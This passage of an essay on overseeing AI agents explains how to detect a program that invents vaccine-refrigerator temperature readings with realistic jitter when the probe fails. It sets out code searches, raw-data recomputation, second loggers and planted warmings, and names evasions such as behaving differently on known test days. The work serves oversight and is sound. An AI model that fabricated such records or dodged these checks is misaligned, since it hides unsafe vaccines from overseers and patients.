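If the probe responds, the program returns a real reading. Otherwise, it returns the last good value plus random jitter with the same spread as the probe's noise. The dashboard no longer shows errors, and a variance check on the record would probably find nothing wrong.

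Suppose the power fails at 1 a.m., stopping both the refrigerator and the probe. The refrigerator warms by 1 degree an hour, passes 8 degrees at 4 a.m. and reaches 11 degrees at 7 a.m., when the power returns. It then cools to 8 degrees by 8 a.m. and 5 degrees by 9 a.m.

The vaccines spent four hours above 8 degrees, but the record shows only one, because the program invented 72 readings of about 5 degrees during the power cut. Manufacturers generally consider both the size and total duration of a temperature change when they judge whether a vaccine is still usable, according to *Temperature Monitoring*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A manufacturer that received this record could approve vaccines it would otherwise reject.

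It is also risky to assume that the temperature stayed the same during a gap in the readings, because a single fault, such as the power cut, may both stop the probe from recording and warm the refrigerator.

### Searching the code for substitute values

The cheapest check is to search the program for any way to record a temperature without reading the probe. Likely places include:

- code that handles errors, such as the `except` branch above
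- default values for missing data
- commands that repeat the last value or draw a line between two readings
- random-number functions
- fixed numbers close to 5

A text search for `except` or `random` finds the example in seconds. Someone then has to trace each result to see whether the value can reach the record. That might take an hour or two for a small program, and the overseer has to repeat it whenever the agent changes the code.

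Many of the results will be harmless. Programmers often test software with mocks, which are stand-ins for real devices or services, and a mock thermometer has to return made-up temperatures. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks in 36% of the code changes in which they worked on tests, compared with 26% for other contributors. Agents working on Home Assistant, a home-automation program, are instructed to use "realistic JSON data" in tests. Programs also commonly wait a random time before retrying a failed connection, so a random-number function is not suspicious in itself.

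The search can miss a substitution made outside the code it covers. The device that connects the probe to the internet might repeat old readings, or a database might fill empty fields with a default. The server might be running a different version of the program from the one the overseer read, which remote attestation would reveal. A checker can also overlook a fault in the code, as FabScore's results suggest.

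### Recomputing the record from raw readings

For a stronger check, the overseer saves every raw reading before it reaches the agent's program, in storage that the agent can read but not change. A short, separate program then rebuilds the record from the raw readings and compares it with the agent's record.

A check of the pipeline should compare individual readings, because summary statistics can be similar even when some readings are invented. On the day of the power cut, the raw data and the agent's record have the same maximum, 11 degrees. Their averages, 5.33 and 5.25 degrees, are close enough to pass a loose comparison, although the refrigerator's true average was 6.0. The raw data contains 216 readings and the agent's record contains 288, and matching them by time exposes the 72 invented values.

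A year of readings needs little storage because it is only about 105,000 numbers. Setting up separate access and maintaining a second program take more effort. False alarms can come from rounding, late messages, calibration corrections or clocks that change for summer time. Recording all times in one time zone prevents the false alarms caused by clock changes.

The saved readings also let the overseer adapt Rewolinski's checks. In a copy of the raw data, the overseer deletes six hours of readings and raises another hour's readings to 10 degrees, then runs a copy of the program on the altered data. If the program is sound, it should report 72 missing values and one warm hour. This takes minutes and doesn't disturb the refrigerator, but the live program may behave differently from the copy.

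Recomputing can't detect false raw readings or a probe that someone has moved to another refrigerator. The agent must not control the device that sends the readings, and ideally the probe would sign each reading.

### Leaving gaps blank

Once the overseer has found the fallback, the agent can replace it with an explicit missing value and a reason, such as "probe did not respond". The database should have no default temperature and should reject any number that doesn't correspond to a raw reading. For handwritten records, CDC likewise tells staff to leave the entry blank if they miss a reading.

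To test whether the program records a blank when it gets no reading, the overseer can unplug the probe for 15 minutes, which should produce three blanks. If temperatures keep appearing, the program is inventing them. This test would expose the code above, but it would miss a program that invents values only when the probe returns garbled data. The overseer should therefore simulate each likely fault, and do so again after every change to the program.

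The drawback is that staff have to deal with gaps in the readings. If the connection fails on 5% of days, they will see gaps on about 18 days a year. To avoid many unnecessary alerts from short interruptions, the program could wait for three missing readings in a row before sending one. The delay of about 15 minutes does little harm in a refrigerator that warms by 1 degree an hour.

Blanks can also mislead, because a daily average doesn't show them unless the report gives the number of readings. A staff member who wants to hide a warm night can leave blanks by unplugging the probe.

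A thermometer with its own battery and memory helps with both problems because it stores the highest and lowest temperatures reached during the gap. CDC advises staff to record these temperatures at the start of each workday. They would show that the refrigerator reached 11 degrees during the power cut, but not how long it stayed above 8.

### Comparing with a second logger

A second battery-powered logger would record the full four hours. The overseer should keep that logger's data where the agent can't access them, so that the agent's program can't copy them.

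To check clinics in a public vaccine programme, American auditors independently measured storage temperatures at 45 providers for two weeks (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Vaccines for Children Program*, 2012). Most readings were within the required ranges, but 76% of the providers had vaccines that spent a total of at least five hours outside them.

The result is old, and it is not a national estimate because the auditors chose the providers from the five regional programmes that ordered the most vaccine. But it shows that serious lapses can be common even when most readings are normal.

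On an uneventful day, a second logger can reveal invented readings only if the refrigerator's own small temperature fluctuations are large enough to measure. Suppose these fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees and each logger adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. Two real records would then have a correlation of about 0.2, while invented jitter would be uncorrelated with the second logger's readings.

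With 288 readings, the correlation for jitter would usually fall within 0.06 of zero, so a full day of invented readings would probably stand out. With the 72 readings from a six-hour gap, it would usually fall within 0.12 of zero, which is too imprecise to be sure whether the readings were invented.

The second logger needs batteries, calibration and someone to collect its data. It can cause false alarms if it is in a different part of the refrigerator, since temperatures near the walls, vents and door are less stable. Putting the two probes side by side avoids this, but then neither would detect a warm shelf elsewhere.

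### Warming the probe on random days

The overseer can change the probe's temperature without warming the vaccines. On a randomly chosen day, someone takes the probe out of the refrigerator, lets it warm by several degrees, notes the time and puts it back. The record should show the same rise and fall. If it stays at 5 degrees, the program did not use the probe's readings.

Suppose the program fabricates the record on a fraction f of days. If the days are independent, the chance that n planted changes include at least one fabricated day is

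1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 5%, 45 planted changes give a 90% chance and 59 give 95%.

| Days with a fabricated record | Planted changes for a 90% chance | Planted changes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

An overseer who plants one change a week needs 45 weeks to be 90% confident that the program fabricates on fewer than about 5% of days, provided the record responds correctly every time. If each change takes 15 minutes, that is about 11 hours of work. After 59 correct responses out of 59, the overseer can be 95% confident, but still can't conclude that the program never fabricates.

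These numbers hold only if every planted change on a fabricated day exposes the fabrication, which is true if the program invents readings all day. But if it does so for only six hours on 5% of days, a brief warming at a random time has a 1.25% chance of falling within those hours. The overseer would then need 184 planted changes for a 90% chance that at least one does.

The most important assumption is that planted days look ordinary, both to the program and to anyone who could change its behaviour. Several practical details can break it:

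- **Time of day.** If the connection usually fails at night and staff warm the probe only during working hours, they may never encounter a fabricated reading.
- **Working equipment.** If staff first check that the probe is connected and fix it if it isn't, they remove the fault that triggers the fabrication.
- **Advance notice.** If the agent can read the calendar that lists the planted changes, it could make the program behave differently on those days. Some models already cheat less when they know that a task is a test.
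- **An unusual signal.** Taking out the probe makes the temperature jump much faster than a failing refrigerator would. A program could let sudden jumps through and still hide slow warming.

Fabricated days that come in clusters are less of a problem if the overseer spreads the planted changes over the whole year. Suppose one fault causes 18 consecutive fabricated days. If the overseer plants changes on 45 days chosen at random from the year, there is about a 91% chance that at least one falls within the fault, compared with about 18% if the 45 days are consecutive.

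A program can fail to respond to a planted change without having invented a value. Many programs remove sudden jumps as errors, so they would delete the planted change too. The overseer should still treat this filtering as a serious fault, because it could also delete the start of a real failure. A more innocent explanation is that the probe had too little time to warm up, which the raw readings would show.

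Planted changes can also cause false alarms among clinic staff, because the CDC tells them to report an out-of-range temperature immediately, label the affected vaccines "do not use" and keep them separate. One person who knows the schedule should be available to confirm that the warming was deliberate. That person should check the second logger first, in case the refrigerator has failed on the same day.

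For most planted changes, the overseer can avoid this problem by warming the probe only from 5 to 7 degrees. Both temperatures are within the permitted range, and the 2-degree change is 20 times the standard deviation of the noise, so a working program will show it clearly. The overseer still needs to warm the probe above 8 degrees occasionally, because a program could report every change within the permitted range and replace only the readings outside it.
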